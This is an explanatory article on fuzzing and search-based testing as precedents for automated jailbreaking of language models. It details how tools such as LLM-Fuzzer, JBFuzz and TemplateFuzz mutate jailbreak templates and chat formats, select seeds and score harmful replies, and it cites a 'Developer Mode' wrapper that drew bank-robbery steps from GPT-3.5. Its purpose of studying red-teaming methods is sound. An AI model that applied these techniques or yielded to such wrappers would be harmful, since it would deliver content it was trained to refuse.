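# Fuzzing and search-based software testing as precedents for automated red-teaming of language models

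## How fuzzing works and how it was carried over to language models

Fuzzing tests a program, called the target, by running it on very many automatically generated inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. Engineers use fuzzing tools, called fuzzers, mostly to find crashes and security holes, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer fuzzing as a service. Two related techniques are search-based testing, which generates inputs by optimising a numerical score, and mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

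In the 2020s researchers began to apply these methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They look for replies that the developer trained the model not to give, rather than for crashes. Using software to search for inputs that produce such replies is called automated red-teaming, and much of its vocabulary (seed, mutation, fitness, coverage, oracle) comes from software testing. These words had fairly exact meanings there because a line of code either ran or did not, and a process either crashed or carried on. Readers need some knowledge of the original methods to judge, for each word separately, whether it keeps its meaning when applied to a language model.

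### Random characters and UNIX

Programmers were feeding programs random input as early as the 1950s, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), a thesis on a recent fuzzer. The word "fuzz" came later. On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home over a dial-up line, and noise on the line kept adding stray characters to his commands. Such noise was common, but Miller was surprised that text editors and network tools crashed on the garbled input instead of rejecting it. He offered the problem to a graduate class as a project, and one of the three teams that tried it succeeded, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter that Miller co-wrote.

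The successful team's results became the field's founding study, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), which a journal published in 1990. The team tested 88 of the standard programs that came with the UNIX operating system, across seven versions of it. Their generator, named fuzz, wrote a stream of random characters, and a script passed the stream to each utility in turn. The streams were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 bytes long. Some held only printable characters, others included control characters, and some included the zero byte, which many programs treat as the end of a text. A second tool imitated a terminal so that the team could also test interactive programs such as screen editors.

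In each run, the utility either crashed and left a core file (a dump of its memory), hung (apparently in an infinite loop), or ended normally, which counted as success whatever it had printed. On the six versions that the team tested at length, the share of utilities that crashed or hung ranged from 24.5% (12 of 49) on IBM's AIX to 33.3% (25 of 75) on Hewlett-Packard machines. AIX had gone through commercial product testing, but Miller and colleagues judged it as prone to these errors as the rest.

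They then traced the crashes to their causes, mostly careless handling of memory, such as writing past the end of an array because the code didn't limit line length. One crash in csh, a program that runs typed commands, came from the five characters `!o%8f`, which a tester working from the manual would probably not have tried. In csh, an exclamation mark followed by text repeats the last command that began with that text. No such command existed, so csh copied the text into an error message and passed the message to a printing routine in which `%8f` is a placeholder for a number. Csh crashed because no number was supplied.

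An oracle decides whether the target's behaviour on an input was a failure. Miller's oracle counted only crashes and hangs as failures, which is about as simple as an oracle can be. In the textbook chapter's example, a Java compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin instead of compiling would pass. But testers don't have to specify the correct output, and the same oracle works for both a text editor and a compiler.

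Miller, Koski and colleagues tested UNIX again in 1995 and found that the systems they could compare had become noticeably more reliable but still had significant failure rates. Another round of testing in 2020 with the classic tools still found many bugs of the same types as in the earlier studies.

### The coverage-guided loop

Most programs first check the format of their input, so purely random bytes mainly test the code that rejects invalid input. Later fuzzers reached deeper code by altering valid inputs and by observing the program as it ran. Engineers classify fuzzers by how much they can observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's outward behaviour, a white-box fuzzer analyses its full logic, and a grey-box fuzzer records little more than which parts of the code ran.

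Coverage-guided fuzzing is a grey-box method that alters existing inputs and keeps the ones that make the target run new code. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) did the most to spread it. Michal Zalewski, then at Google, released AFL in November 2013, and its best-known successor, AFL++, branched off in 2017, according to *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026).

Before AFL runs a program, a special compiler adds a few instructions at every branch point, a place where execution can go more than one way. Each stretch of code between branch points, called a basic block, gets a random number. Whenever execution passes from one block to another, the added instructions combine the two blocks' numbers into an address in a 64-kilobyte table and add one to the count stored there. After the run, the table shows which jumps between blocks took place and roughly how often. The record is slightly inexact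 because some jumps share an address with another, about 7% of them in a program with 10,000 branch points, according to figures in AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which preserves Zalewski's design notes. But AFL can compare two such tables in microseconds, and speed matters more here than an exact record.

Then the loop starts:

1. **Pick a seed.** The user supplies one or more sample inputs, called seeds, which form a queue. AFL takes the next one, with a preference for small files on which the target runs fast.
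2. **Mutate it.** A mutation operator is a rule for turning one input into another. AFL first works through the file systematically, flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as the largest number that fits in two bytes. Later it stacks several changes at random, deletes or duplicates pieces, and splices two inputs together.
3. **Run the target** on the result, with a time limit.
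4. **Read the table** of jumps.
5. **Keep the input if it did something new.** If the run contained a jump that no earlier run had made, the input joins the queue and becomes a seed itself. The same happens if a count moves into a new range (the ranges are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on). A block that ran twice where it had always run once is therefore new, and a loop that went round 48 times instead of 47 is not. AFL throws every other input away.
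6. **Report crashes.** If the target crashed or ran out of time in a way not seen before, AFL saves the input for a person to examine. Then it goes back for the next mutation, and carries on until somebody stops it.

Step 5 doesn't refer to failure because the loop searches for unvisited code, on the assumption that some of the faults are there. It finds crashes as it runs.

Zalewski's notes include a small experiment on how much the feedback helps. The target was GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to text files, and the only seed was a dummy text file, which exercised 163 distinct jumps. Blind mutation, which uses no feedback, raised that to 205 in a single round and to 265 after about as many runs as the guided versions had. AFL with its full rule reached 2,597. Blind mutation produced the first four bytes of a valid edit list, while AFL produced a list with four separate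 sections without being given a description of the format. The experiment covered one program and was run by the tool's author, but the difference is about tenfold, which leaves some room for error. There is less evidence on actual bugs. In a second run, which started from a valid edit list, AFL found one crash and blind mutation found none.

### Four bytes, one at a time

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, show where the advantage comes from with a toy program that reads four characters and crashes only on the word `bad!`. The program checks the characters in order and ends at the first one that does not match.

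A byte can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴ = 4,294,967,296 possible four-byte inputs. A fuzzer that generates four random bytes each time needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to produce a specific one.

Now let the fuzzer start from a seed with no correct letter, say `xxxx`, and change one randomly chosen byte to a random value at each try. To get past the first check it has to pick the first of the four positions (a chance of 1/4) and write `b` there (1/256). The chance per try is

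p = 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024.

The fuzzer needs at least one try, and with probability 1 − p that try fails and it has to start again. The expected number of tries, E, is therefore 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = 1,024. The successful input, such as `bxxx`, runs a branch that no earlier input ran, so the fuzzer keeps it. The chance per try of getting from `bxxx` to `baxx` is again 1/1,024, and the same is true for each of the last two letters. Finding the whole word takes about 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries, roughly a millionth of the number needed with blind guessing.

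The fuzzer needs fewer tries because it keeps the intermediate inputs. If it always went back to `xxxx`, it would never find the word, since changing a single byte cannot turn `xxxx` into `bad!`. A mutation that spoils a letter already found wastes only one try, because the good input stays in the queue.

The figure of 4,096 depends on two conditions. First, the fuzzer must spend its tries on the newest seed and move on as soon as it finds a better one. AFL itself stays on each seed longer. Böhme and colleagues calculate that if it makes 65,536 mutations of each seed before taking the next, it needs about 262,000 tries to reach the crash. Their modified version, AFLFast, gives a new seed only a few tries and doubles the number each time it returns to that seed, which reduces the total to about 4,000. Second, the target program must check the letters separately, so that the fuzzer can detect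 a partly correct input. If the program compared all four bytes in a single step, `badx` would run exactly the same code as `xxxx`, and the fuzzer would have no reason to keep it.

### Search-based testing, and the two meanings of "mutation"

Search-based testing deals with targets of that sort by measuring how close each input came to reaching them. The tools search for an input instead of deriving it because no general procedure can work out, for every program, an input that reaches a given line. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) notes that this problem is undecidable. According to slides from EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests for Java programs, the engineer writes a function that scores tests, called the fitness function, instead of a method that constructs them. For example, suppose a piece of code returns "true" only if x = 2(y + 1). The distance |x − 2(y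 + 1)| can serve as the fitness, with zero as the goal. For y = 3, the value x = 10 scores 2 and x = 9 scores 1, so the search algorithm prefers 9 and soon arrives at 8. A record of branches would show no difference between 10 and 9, since both return "false". The search algorithm can be almost anything that improves a score by trial, from simple hill-climbing to genetic algorithms, which recombine the best candidates found so far.

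Mutation testing changes the program instead of the inputs. The engineer makes a small change to the code, for instance from 2(y + 1) to 2(y − 1), and runs the existing tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. For x = 0 and y = 5, the correct result is "false" and both versions return it, so a test with these inputs misses the planted fault. For x = 12 and y = 5, the correct result is "true" but the mutant returns "false", so a test with these inputs catches the fault. The share of mutants that a set of tests catches measures the quality of the tests rather than the quality of the program.

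In fuzzing, "mutation" means changing the inputs given to a fixed target, but in mutation testing it means changing the target to see whether the existing tests detect the change. *The Fuzzing Book*, an online textbook, covers the two in separate chapters, "Mutation-Based Fuzzing" and "Mutation Analysis". Other writers blur the distinction. Miller's textbook chapter uses "mutation testing" for the alteration of inputs. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) does the same, with a "mutation testing framework" that rewords prompts and leaves the model unchanged. In the older and stricter usage, this method is a form of fuzzing. A reader who sees that a model has undergone mutation testing may therefore wrongly assume that someone checked how good the tests were.

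### Language models, jailbreaks and judges

A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a given text plausibly. Training adjusts the network's many numerical parameters. The text a user enters is called the prompt. Further training makes the model follow instructions but refuse some, such as requests for help with a crime. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

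A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. An early version declined to explain how to rob a bank, but listed steps when the question was wrapped in an instruction to simulate a "Developer Mode". The same wrapper failed on the upgraded version. People wanted automation because each upgrade can make a collection of handwritten attacks useless, and somebody has to write new ones.

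Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do. The term first referred to attacks by human experts. In automated red-teaming, software does the search, usually another language model that writes prompts, reads the replies and tries again. Researchers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the oracle classifies as failures of the target.

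The oracle in that definition is usually a judge, another language model instructed to decide whether a reply breaks the rules. People seldom fill this role because a search may produce thousands of replies. Unlike a core file, which records an actual crash, a judge's verdict is an interpretation of text and can be wrong. When Moshood and colleagues had people check 312 failures that automated judges had flagged, 19 held up.

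### The loop with a model in it

The proposal to treat a jailbreak as a kind of bug is now common enough that *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026), a paper on a different subject, mentions it as background. In red-teaming, the language model is the target of the fuzzing, and very often a second model is part of the fuzzer. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Based Fuzzing Techniques*, survey a separate field, in which language models help to fuzz ordinary programs. There the model is mostly part of the fuzzer and might, for example, write test programs for a compiler.

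Most red-teaming tools borrow only part of the fuzzing loop and improvise the rest. LLM-Fuzzer, for instance, had no code coverage or crashes to guide it and instead kept prompts that drew harmful replies. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the loop most fully, naming a counterpart for each part of a coverage-guided fuzzer. It tests a model instructed to play a role, such as a tutor who must not hand over complete solutions. Each input is a scenario consisting of a simulated user with a background and a goal that puts pressure on one of the role's rules. For the tutor, the user could be a student whose assignment is due in an hour. Another model plays the student for eight turns, and a judge scores every reply against every rule as a clear breach, a partial violation or full adherence.

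RoleFUZZER replaces AFL's table of jumps with a grid of 64 cells, one for each combination of four kinds of user goal, four ways of pursuing it, and four rules. After each round of 30 conversations, a planner writes new scenarios aimed at the cells with few observations. RoleFUZZER also keeps the scenario that led to the worst breach in each cell and mutates it by making the user's manner more or less intense, or by moving the same conflict into a different situation. Unlike AFL, RoleFUZZER has to keep its inputs plausible, because Ghate and colleagues want failures that a real student could cause. A monitoring model therefore rejects any turn in which the simulated user drifts out of character.

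RoleFUZZER's loop resembles that of a software fuzzer, but it runs at a much smaller scale. A full campaign has 240 conversations, while Böhme and colleagues observed that AFL often ran 80,000 mutations of a single seed in about a minute. Because most attempts in fuzzing find nothing, the method is more practical when each attempt is as fast as AFL's.

Coverage has the least settled counterpart in language-model testing. A language model runs practically the same code whatever the prompt, so branch counts barely distinguish one prompt from another. Researchers have tried substitutes ranging from grids like RoleFUZZER's to neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. The table lists the pairings as their proponents describe them.

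| Part of a fuzzer | In software testing | Proposed counterpart in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A program | A language model, with any instructions its developer has given it |
| Seed | A sample input, such as a valid image file | A prompt, often a jailbreak that a person wrote, or a scenario |
| Mutation operator | Flipping, inserting or deleting bytes | Rewording or recombining text, usually by means of another model |
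| Coverage | Branches of code that ran | An open question |
| Oracle | A crash or a hang | A judge's verdict on the reply |

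## Starting inputs and the ways of changing them

A fuzzer's seed corpus is its stored collection of starting inputs, or seeds. A valid seed passes the format checks that reject random bytes, and a slightly changed copy usually keeps enough of the format to reach the code behind those checks. It also helps for the seeds to be varied. The corpus for an image viewer might include a greyscale picture, an animation and a picture with a transparent background, since changing a few bytes won't turn one of these into another.

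In 2007 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy recorded which blocks of code ran for each file in a large collection, used the record to select the best files, and gave those to a conventional fuzzer. In AFL++'s *Historical Notes*, Zalewski calls this work AFL's main inspiration and reports that it found a significant number of interesting vulnerabilities.

AFL adds new files to the corpus as it runs and keeps the old ones, because a single file often cannot contain every feature of a format. For most targets the corpus grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 files. AFL adds 10–30% of these because they trigger a new jump between blocks, and the rest because they change how often a jump occurs. Some earlier fuzzers kept one input and evolved it towards higher coverage. In Zalewski's tests, preserved in the AFL++ documentation, that approach did hardly better than blind mutation.

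### Which seed next, and for how long

With thousands of seeds in the queue, the order and the time spent on each make a large difference. AFL goes through the queue in order but skips most of it. It gives every entry a score that rises with running time and file size, and records the lowest-scoring entry for each jump. Then, for each jump that its working set doesn't yet cover, it adds that jump's lowest-scoring entry and marks all the jumps the entry makes as covered. Suppose entry A makes jumps 1, 2 and 3, entry B makes 3 and 4, and entry C makes 1, 2 and 4, with A scoring lowest and C highest. AFL adds A, which covers the first three jumps, and B, which covers the fourth, so C is redundant.

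The set of favoured entries is usually five to ten times smaller than the queue. AFL keeps the other entries but seldom uses them. It skips them 99% of the time while any favoured entry has not yet been fuzzed. Once all the favoured entries have been fuzzed, AFL skips each of the others 95% of the time if it has been fuzzed before and 75% of the time if it has not.

Fuzzing researchers call the number of mutations that a seed receives its energy. *Registered Report* (Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2022) documents how AFL sets it. AFL multiplies a base figure by a factor of 0.1 to 3, depending on how fast the target runs on the seed, and by a factor of 0.25 to 3, depending on how much code the seed covers. Seeds found recently get more energy. So do seeds many generations removed from the user's original file, because a blind fuzzer would have had trouble producing them.

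Böhme and colleagues showed that this schedule still sends most inputs down the same few paths through the code. They ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, and counted the inputs that took each path. About 30% of the paths had received a single input, while 10% had received between 1,000 and 100,000 each. The paths that receive the most inputs are often the ones that reject invalid files. A mutated image file will probably take such a path, and a further mutation of that file almost certainly will, so a fuzzer that gives every seed similar energy keeps testing the rejection code.

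Their tool AFLFast sets the energy of the seed that takes path *i* by a formula they call a power schedule:

energy(i) = min( α(i)/β × 2^s(i) / f(i), M )

Here α(i) is AFL's own figure, β is a constant that keeps early visits short, s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen the seed before, f(i) is the number of inputs that have taken the same path so far, and M is an upper limit. The doubling with s(i) shortened the search for `bad!`. Dividing by f(i) moves effort away from paths that many inputs have already taken. Suppose α/β is 1,000 and the fuzzer has chosen two seeds five times each, so that 2^s is 32. If 16 inputs have taken the first seed's path and 32,000 have taken the second's, the first seed gets 1,000 × 32 / 16 = 2,000 mutations and the second gets one.

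AFLFast exposed nine previously unreported vulnerabilities in GNU binutils, the collection of tools that includes nm. It found six of them about seven times as fast as AFL, which missed the other three in eight 24-hour runs. Böhme and colleagues expected AFL to find those three too if it ran longer. Both tools use the same mutation operators, so they can produce the same inputs, and the schedule only affects how soon they do.

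### Changing bytes, and why it ruins a sentence

AFL's byte operators ignore the file format. AFL runs its systematic stage first because the crashing inputs found there tend to differ only slightly from their harmless parents, which helps an engineer see the cause. In the random stage, AFL stacks between 2 and 128 changes, according to Fioraldi and colleagues.

Single-byte changes rarely produce a whole keyword such as `SELECT`, so the user can supply a dictionary of short strings for AFL to insert. AFL also finds some strings itself. If changing any byte in a run always alters the program's path in the same way, the program is probably comparing that run with a fixed value, and AFL adds the run to its dictionary. AFL then combines the strings at random and uses the record of jumps to identify which combinations did something new. This is enough for it to rebuild much of the grammar of languages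 such as SQL and JavaScript.

Grammar-aware fuzzers have the rules of the input format from the start, so they can parse an input into a tree and replace one branch with another of the same kind. In `(3 + 4) * 2`, replacing the branch `3 + 4` with `9 - 1` keeps the expression valid, whereas deleting a random byte may remove a bracket and make it invalid.

Changing the bytes of English text usually alters or destroys its meaning. In the usual encoding, the letter c is the eight bits 01100011. Flipping them one at a time turns "cat" into "bat", "aat", "gat", "kat", "sat", "Cat" and "#at", and the eighth flip gives a byte that is not a character on its own. Only the capital letter preserves the meaning of "The cat is asleep". "Bat" gives a grammatical sentence about a different animal, and most of the others give no sentence at all. A grammar of English would not help much, because a grammatical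 sentence can still be meaningless or mean something unrelated.

An ordinary fuzzer can tolerate this kind of damage because testing a bad mutant takes less than a millisecond and the record of jumps identifies the rare good one. Each attempt on a language model takes much longer, and the record of jumps doesn't help. Yu and colleagues therefore abandoned byte changes and had a language model rewrite the text. They argue that garbled prompts are unlikely to work, but they did not test a byte-level operator.

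### The seeds and operators of LLM-Fuzzer

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the first release of a tool that applies fuzzing's seeds and mutation operators to language models. A revised version, LLM-Fuzzer, followed at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. The tool is the best-documented attempt to do this, and researchers compare later tools against it.

Its seeds are templates, originally handwritten texts that set up a scenario and leave a blank for a question the model ought to refuse. The team took a published collection and kept the 77 templates that accept any question and fit in a single message. In the 2023 tests, before any changes, the best template worked for 99 of 100 questions on ChatGPT. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, all the templates together worked for 54 questions, and 47 of the 77 worked for none.

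For the 2024 experiments, the team picked 100 questions for which every seed had failed on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and a newer version of GPT-3.5. The seeds scored 0% in those experiments because the team chose the questions this way, so the score doesn't measure how well handwritten templates work in general.

There are five mutation operators, each of them an instruction to a language model, here GPT-3.5:

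- *Generate* produces a new template in the same style with different content.
- *Crossover* blends two templates into one.
- *Expand* adds material at the beginning. The team found that models often failed to follow instructions to insert it elsewhere.
- *Shorten* condenses a template, which is useful when it outgrows the length that the target accepts.
- *Rephrase* rewrites every sentence with the aim of keeping the meaning.

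Generate and Crossover add variety, while the other three operators adjust existing templates. The rewriting model's output is partly random, so applying the same operator twice to the same seed gives two different templates.

In each round, LLM-Fuzzer selects a template, applies a random operator, puts a question into the blank, and sends the result to the target. A small classifier that the team trained for this purpose judges whether the reply is harmful. If it is, LLM-Fuzzer adds the new template to the pool of seeds. Otherwise, it discards the template. To rate a template across questions, LLM-Fuzzer tries it on all 100 and uses the share that succeed as the reward.

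### Selecting seeds with a tree

LLM-Fuzzer arranges its templates in a tree. The 77 seeds hang from a common root, and every successful mutant hangs from the template that produced it. To select a template, the program starts at the root and moves at each step to the child with the highest score:

score = r / visits + √( 2 ln(parent visits) / visits )

A child's visits are the rounds that have passed through it, and r is the total reward from those rounds. The first term is the average reward so far. The second term is large for children with few visits, so the program also tries templates it has rarely used.

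Take a parent with 40 visits. One child has collected a reward of 2 in 5 visits, and another has collected 14 in 20.

- Child with 5 visits: 2/5 + √(2 ln 40 / 5) = 0.40 + 1.21 = 1.61
- Child with 20 visits: 14/20 + √(2 ln 40 / 20) = 0.70 + 0.61 = 1.31

The program picks the child with 5 visits, although its average is much lower, because five attempts are too few to judge it by. If three more visits bring no reward, its score falls to 2/8 + √(2 ln 43 / 8) = 1.22, below the other child's 1.31, and the program picks the other child instead. The 2023 release used the same formula, except that it put an adjustable weight on the second term and added 1 to the visits under the root.

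The method that LLM-Fuzzer adapts, Monte Carlo tree search, always follows a branch to its end. Yu and colleagues found that this concentrated the search on the descendants of a few seeds, and they made two changes. At each step down the tree the program now stops with a probability of 10% and uses the template it has reached, so a good template can serve again after it has had descendants. They also reduced the reward for success deep in the tree:

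reward = max( reward − 0.1 × path length, 0.2 )

The path length includes the root, so a mutant of an original seed has a path length of 2 and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a complete success. A mutant one generation further down earns 0.7, and from a path length of 8 onwards the reward is the minimum of 0.2. Any success earns at least this minimum. When the reward is based on the share of 100 questions for which a template works, a mutant of an original seed therefore earns 0.2 whether it works for one question or for 40 (0.4 − 0.2), so the reward doesn't distinguish a fairly good template from a nearly useless one in that range.

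AFL treats depth the opposite way, giving more energy to seeds that took many generations to produce. In a program, many generations often mean that the input has passed several checks and got to code that is hard to reach. In LLM-Fuzzer, they mean that the same original has been rewritten many times, and there is no evidence that the latest version gets any further inside the model.

### How much the selection and the operators contributed

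Yu and colleagues tested which parts of LLM-Fuzzer matter by running versions with one part replaced or removed (an ablation) against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each version had 50,000 queries, enough to test about 500 new templates on 100 questions each. The table shows the share of the 100 questions for which the best single template worked, and the share for which at least one of the best five did.

| Version | Best template | Best five together |
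|---|---|---|
| Full design | 57.8% | 85.0% |
| Random selection | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Selection in turn | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| Selection by a similar score, without a tree | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| Without Generate | 54.4% | 82.3% |
| Without Crossover | 52.4% | 79.2% |
| Without Expand | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Without Shorten | 55.3% | 83.0% |
| Without Rephrase | 55.6% | 83.8% |

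Most of the benefit comes from taking past success into account in some way. Random selection lowers the best template's result by more than 23 points. The tree seems to add little, since ordinary tree search did worse than selecting by a similar score without a tree, and the full design beat that simpler method by only 4 points.

Removing any one operator lowers the result by 2 to 6 points. These figures are averages over five runs, and the full design's result had a standard deviation of 3 points, so the losses for Shorten and Rephrase could be chance. Operators with small losses may still be useful, because each test left the other four in place, and a model that can expand, blend and rephrase templates can presumably make up for the lack of an instruction to shorten them.

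All of this concerns old models. Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from July 2023, and developers have replaced it and GPT-3.5 several times over.

### What later tools changed

Three successors from 2025 and 2026 kept the general design and changed its parts. *TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added operators, learned from earlier rounds which seeds and operators to choose, and gave up on a template once it had failed on a tenth of the questions. On GPT-4o, with 4,000 queries for 200 questions, it succeeded on 98% of the questions, compared with 28% for GPTFuzzer. Giving up early mattered most, since the success rate fell to 31% without it and to 76% without the learned choices.

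Much of that gap is due to the query limit. GPTFuzzer tries every template on every question, so it can test only 20 templates in 4,000 queries. The comparison shows that GPTFuzzer uses queries inefficiently, but not how the two would compare with a higher limit. AFL similarly uses a time limit to cut off slow inputs, because faster ones may reach the same code.

In *JBFuzz*, Gohil (2025) started from newly written seeds, on the grounds that developers can train their models against templates that have been public for years. Ordinary seed files don't have this problem, because a valid image stays valid and fixing one crash doesn't usually make the other samples less useful.

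Gohil also replaced the rewriting model with a program that swaps words for synonyms. It produces 389 mutants a second, against 0.84 for a language model. Total run time falls by much less, because most of it is spent waiting for the target model to respond. In one run on GPT-3.5, the tool made 380 attempts in 584 seconds, or about 1.5 seconds each. A language model would have added about 1.2 seconds to each attempt, so the synonym program cut the total time by a little less than half.

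Gohil's success rates for seed selection seem to contradict the LLM-Fuzzer ablation. Four of the five selection methods, including random choice, succeeded on all 100 questions on GPT-3.5, and the fifth succeeded on 88%. Success rates can't distinguish between methods that succeed on every question, so the number of attempts is more informative. Random choice needed 624 attempts, and choice weighted by past success needed 435.

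The difference between guided and random selection reappears on a harder target. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mutate the chat format, meaning the fixed instructions, labels and markers that surround a user's message, instead of the message. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their best format worked for 95.6% of harmful questions with guided selection and 74.0% with random selection. They also ran GPTFuzzer on this model, with different questions and 100 new templates, and measured 41.7% for the best template and 72.1% for the best five. Those figures are lower than in the original ablation, but the run was much shorter.

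Most of the models targeted in these three studies are now out of date, so the success rates are poor evidence about current models. The comparisons between methods should be more informative, because they depend less on how resistant a particular model is.

### Keeping successes instead of novelties

AFL keeps an input if it reaches new code, whether or not it causes a failure, while LLM-Fuzzer keeps a template only if an attack using it succeeds. Under LLM-Fuzzer's rule, a fuzzer testing the program that crashes on `bad!` would discard `bxxx`, `baxx` and `badx`, since none of them causes a crash, and would lose its whole advantage over random guessing.

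AFL's crash exploration mode has a comparable rule. According to the notes in AFL++, it starts from an input known to cause a crash and discards every mutant that doesn't cause one. Engineers use it to work out how serious a known crash is. LLM-Fuzzer applies much the same rule to the entire search.

The damage depends on how many questions each template is tested on. With 100 questions, the fuzzer can keep a template that works for only three, and one of its mutants may work for thirty. With one question, a template either works or fails. Yu and colleagues also tested this single-question version, allowing up to 500 queries for each of the 100 questions. LLM-Fuzzer succeeded on about 97 questions with GPT-3.5, after an average of 225 queries, and on 90 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, after an average of 345.

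The tree can hardly have contributed to those results. If every run starts afresh from the 77 seeds, as the description suggests, no mutant joins the tree until one succeeds, and the run then ends. All rewards are zero until then, so the first term of the selection score is zero and the second makes the program pick the seed with the fewest visits. The successful prompts were single rewrites of handwritten templates, found after about three tries per seed on GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that a language model is an effective mutation operator, but it doesn't show that the search works.

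In JBFuzz, Gohil's algorithm, a successful mutant never becomes a seed. It only makes the program more likely to choose the mutant's parent again. Yet JBFuzz succeeded on an average of 99% of questions across nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. It seems that a tool did not need to reuse successful mutants as seeds to succeed against models of that period, although this step gives coverage-guided fuzzing most of its power.

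Tools that build on earlier successes tend to find the same thing again. When Goel and colleagues used GPTFuzzer, they noticed that its templates often worked for the same questions and failed on the harder ones. Experiments on ordinary programs suggest a similar problem. Fioraldi and colleagues compared AFL's rule of keeping whatever is new with a rule based only on a fitness score, and found no benefit from using the score alone. They called these findings preliminary, after running two of nine planned experiments.

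LLM-Fuzzer's depth penalty spreads the search over more of the original seeds, but templates with different ancestors may still exploit the same weakness. An archive that forces variety, such as RoleFUZZER's grid of 64 cells, addresses this more directly. A narrow search may be good enough for measuring how often the worst template works, but a developer who wants a list of different weaknesses to fix needs a rule that rewards variety.

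### Whether the new prompt still asks the same thing

A crash counts as a failure whatever the input file was supposed to show, so a byte operator can destroy the picture in an image file without making the verdict less reliable. With a language model, however, the verdict depends on what the prompt asked for. Suppose a tutor model must not give complete solutions, and an operator shortens "Give me the full solution to exercise 4" to "Help me with exercise 4". A helpful reply now breaks no rule, but a judge that still assesses it against the original request may record a failure.

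LLM-Fuzzer avoids the crudest form of this error by mutating only the template and then inserting the question word for word. The mutated template can still change the request. In one example from Yu and colleagues, Generate turned a scenario about answering questions into one about translation. LLM-Fuzzer judges only the reply and does not compare the new template with the old one, even for Rephrase, which is meant to preserve the meaning.

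Gohil tested how much a template's wording can change. The synonym program replaces each word of the template with probability p, matching nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, and leaves the question unchanged. Gohil expected high values of p to produce nonsense, but on GPT-3.5 every value tested led to success on all 100 questions. This took 380 attempts at p = 0.25, a high of 639 at p = 0.75, and 474 at p = 1, where the program tries to replace every word. Since the count did not rise steadily with p, chance probably accounts for part of the differences. At least on this easy target, the exact sense of a template mattered less than people usually assume when they argue against byte changes.

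Changing the input may also confuse the model so badly that its replies become worthless. To guard against this, Shen and colleagues give the target 1,140 ordinary multiple-choice questions under each new chat format. They keep a format as a seed only if accuracy hardly drops and the attack works better than average. On the six models for which they report both figures, the best format lowered accuracy by at most 2.75 percentage points. Deleting the format lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 30 points and often led to meaningless repetition. The accuracy test can show that the model still understands ordinary questions, but someone still has to read the harmful prompt and its reply together to tell whether the model answered what the tester meant to ask.

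## Searching for failures with a score

LLM-Fuzzer discards a template that fails, even if it nearly succeeded. Search-based testing uses near misses, because its fitness function scores how close each attempt came. This works only if the score improves gradually as the input gets closer to the goal, and such a score may not exist for a language model that refuses nearly everything.

### Distance to a condition

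Suppose a line of code runs only when `x == 4200`. The standard score for such a condition is the branch distance, here |x − 4200|, which is zero when the condition holds. An input of x = 10 scores 4,190 and x = 4,000 scores 200, so the algorithm keeps 4,000 and continues from there.

McMinn lists similar formulas for other conditions. If a must be at most b, the distance is a − b when a is larger and zero otherwise. If two conditions must both hold, the tester adds their distances. For `x == 4200 and y == 7`, the input x = 4,000, y = 10 scores 200 + 3 = 203. If either condition is enough, the tester uses the smaller distance.

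The simplest search algorithm is hill climbing, which starts from one input, tries its neighbours, moves to a better one and repeats until no neighbour is better. With steps of 1, getting from x = 10 to x = 4,200 takes 4,190 moves. Bogdan Korel published a faster method in 1990, which takes longer steps in any direction that helps. Suppose each move is twice as long as the one before, and the length goes back to 1 after a move that doesn't help. Starting from 10, the search tries 9, which is worse, and then 11, 13, 17, 25 and so on up to 4,105. It then tries 8,201, which is too far, so it starts again from 4,105 with a step of 1. It reaches 4,200 after 31 runs of the program, not counting the first.

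Hill climbing stops at the first input that no small change improves, even if a far better one exists elsewhere. A genetic algorithm is less likely to get stuck this way because it works on a population of inputs. In each generation it chooses each parent, often by drawing two inputs at random and taking the one with the better score. It makes offspring by swapping parts between two parents (crossover) and changing a few parts at random (mutation).

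Code behind several conditions needs a slightly different score. In one of McMinn's examples, the target runs only if i is between 10 and 20 and, after that, j is between 0 and 10. McMinn describes a solution by Wegener and colleagues, who scale the branch distance to a number between 0 and 1 and add the number of later conditions the run never reached. An input with i = 9 then scores slightly more than 1, one with i = −50 scores higher, and any input that passes the check on i scores at most 1. Counting only the unmet conditions would give 2 to every input that fails at i and 1 to every input that fails at j, without showing which inputs in each group are closer to passing.

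### The flag problem

The branch distance is useful only if the program compares the numbers at the point where it branches. Programmers often make the comparison earlier and store only the answer:

`match = (x == 4200)`

`if match: ...`

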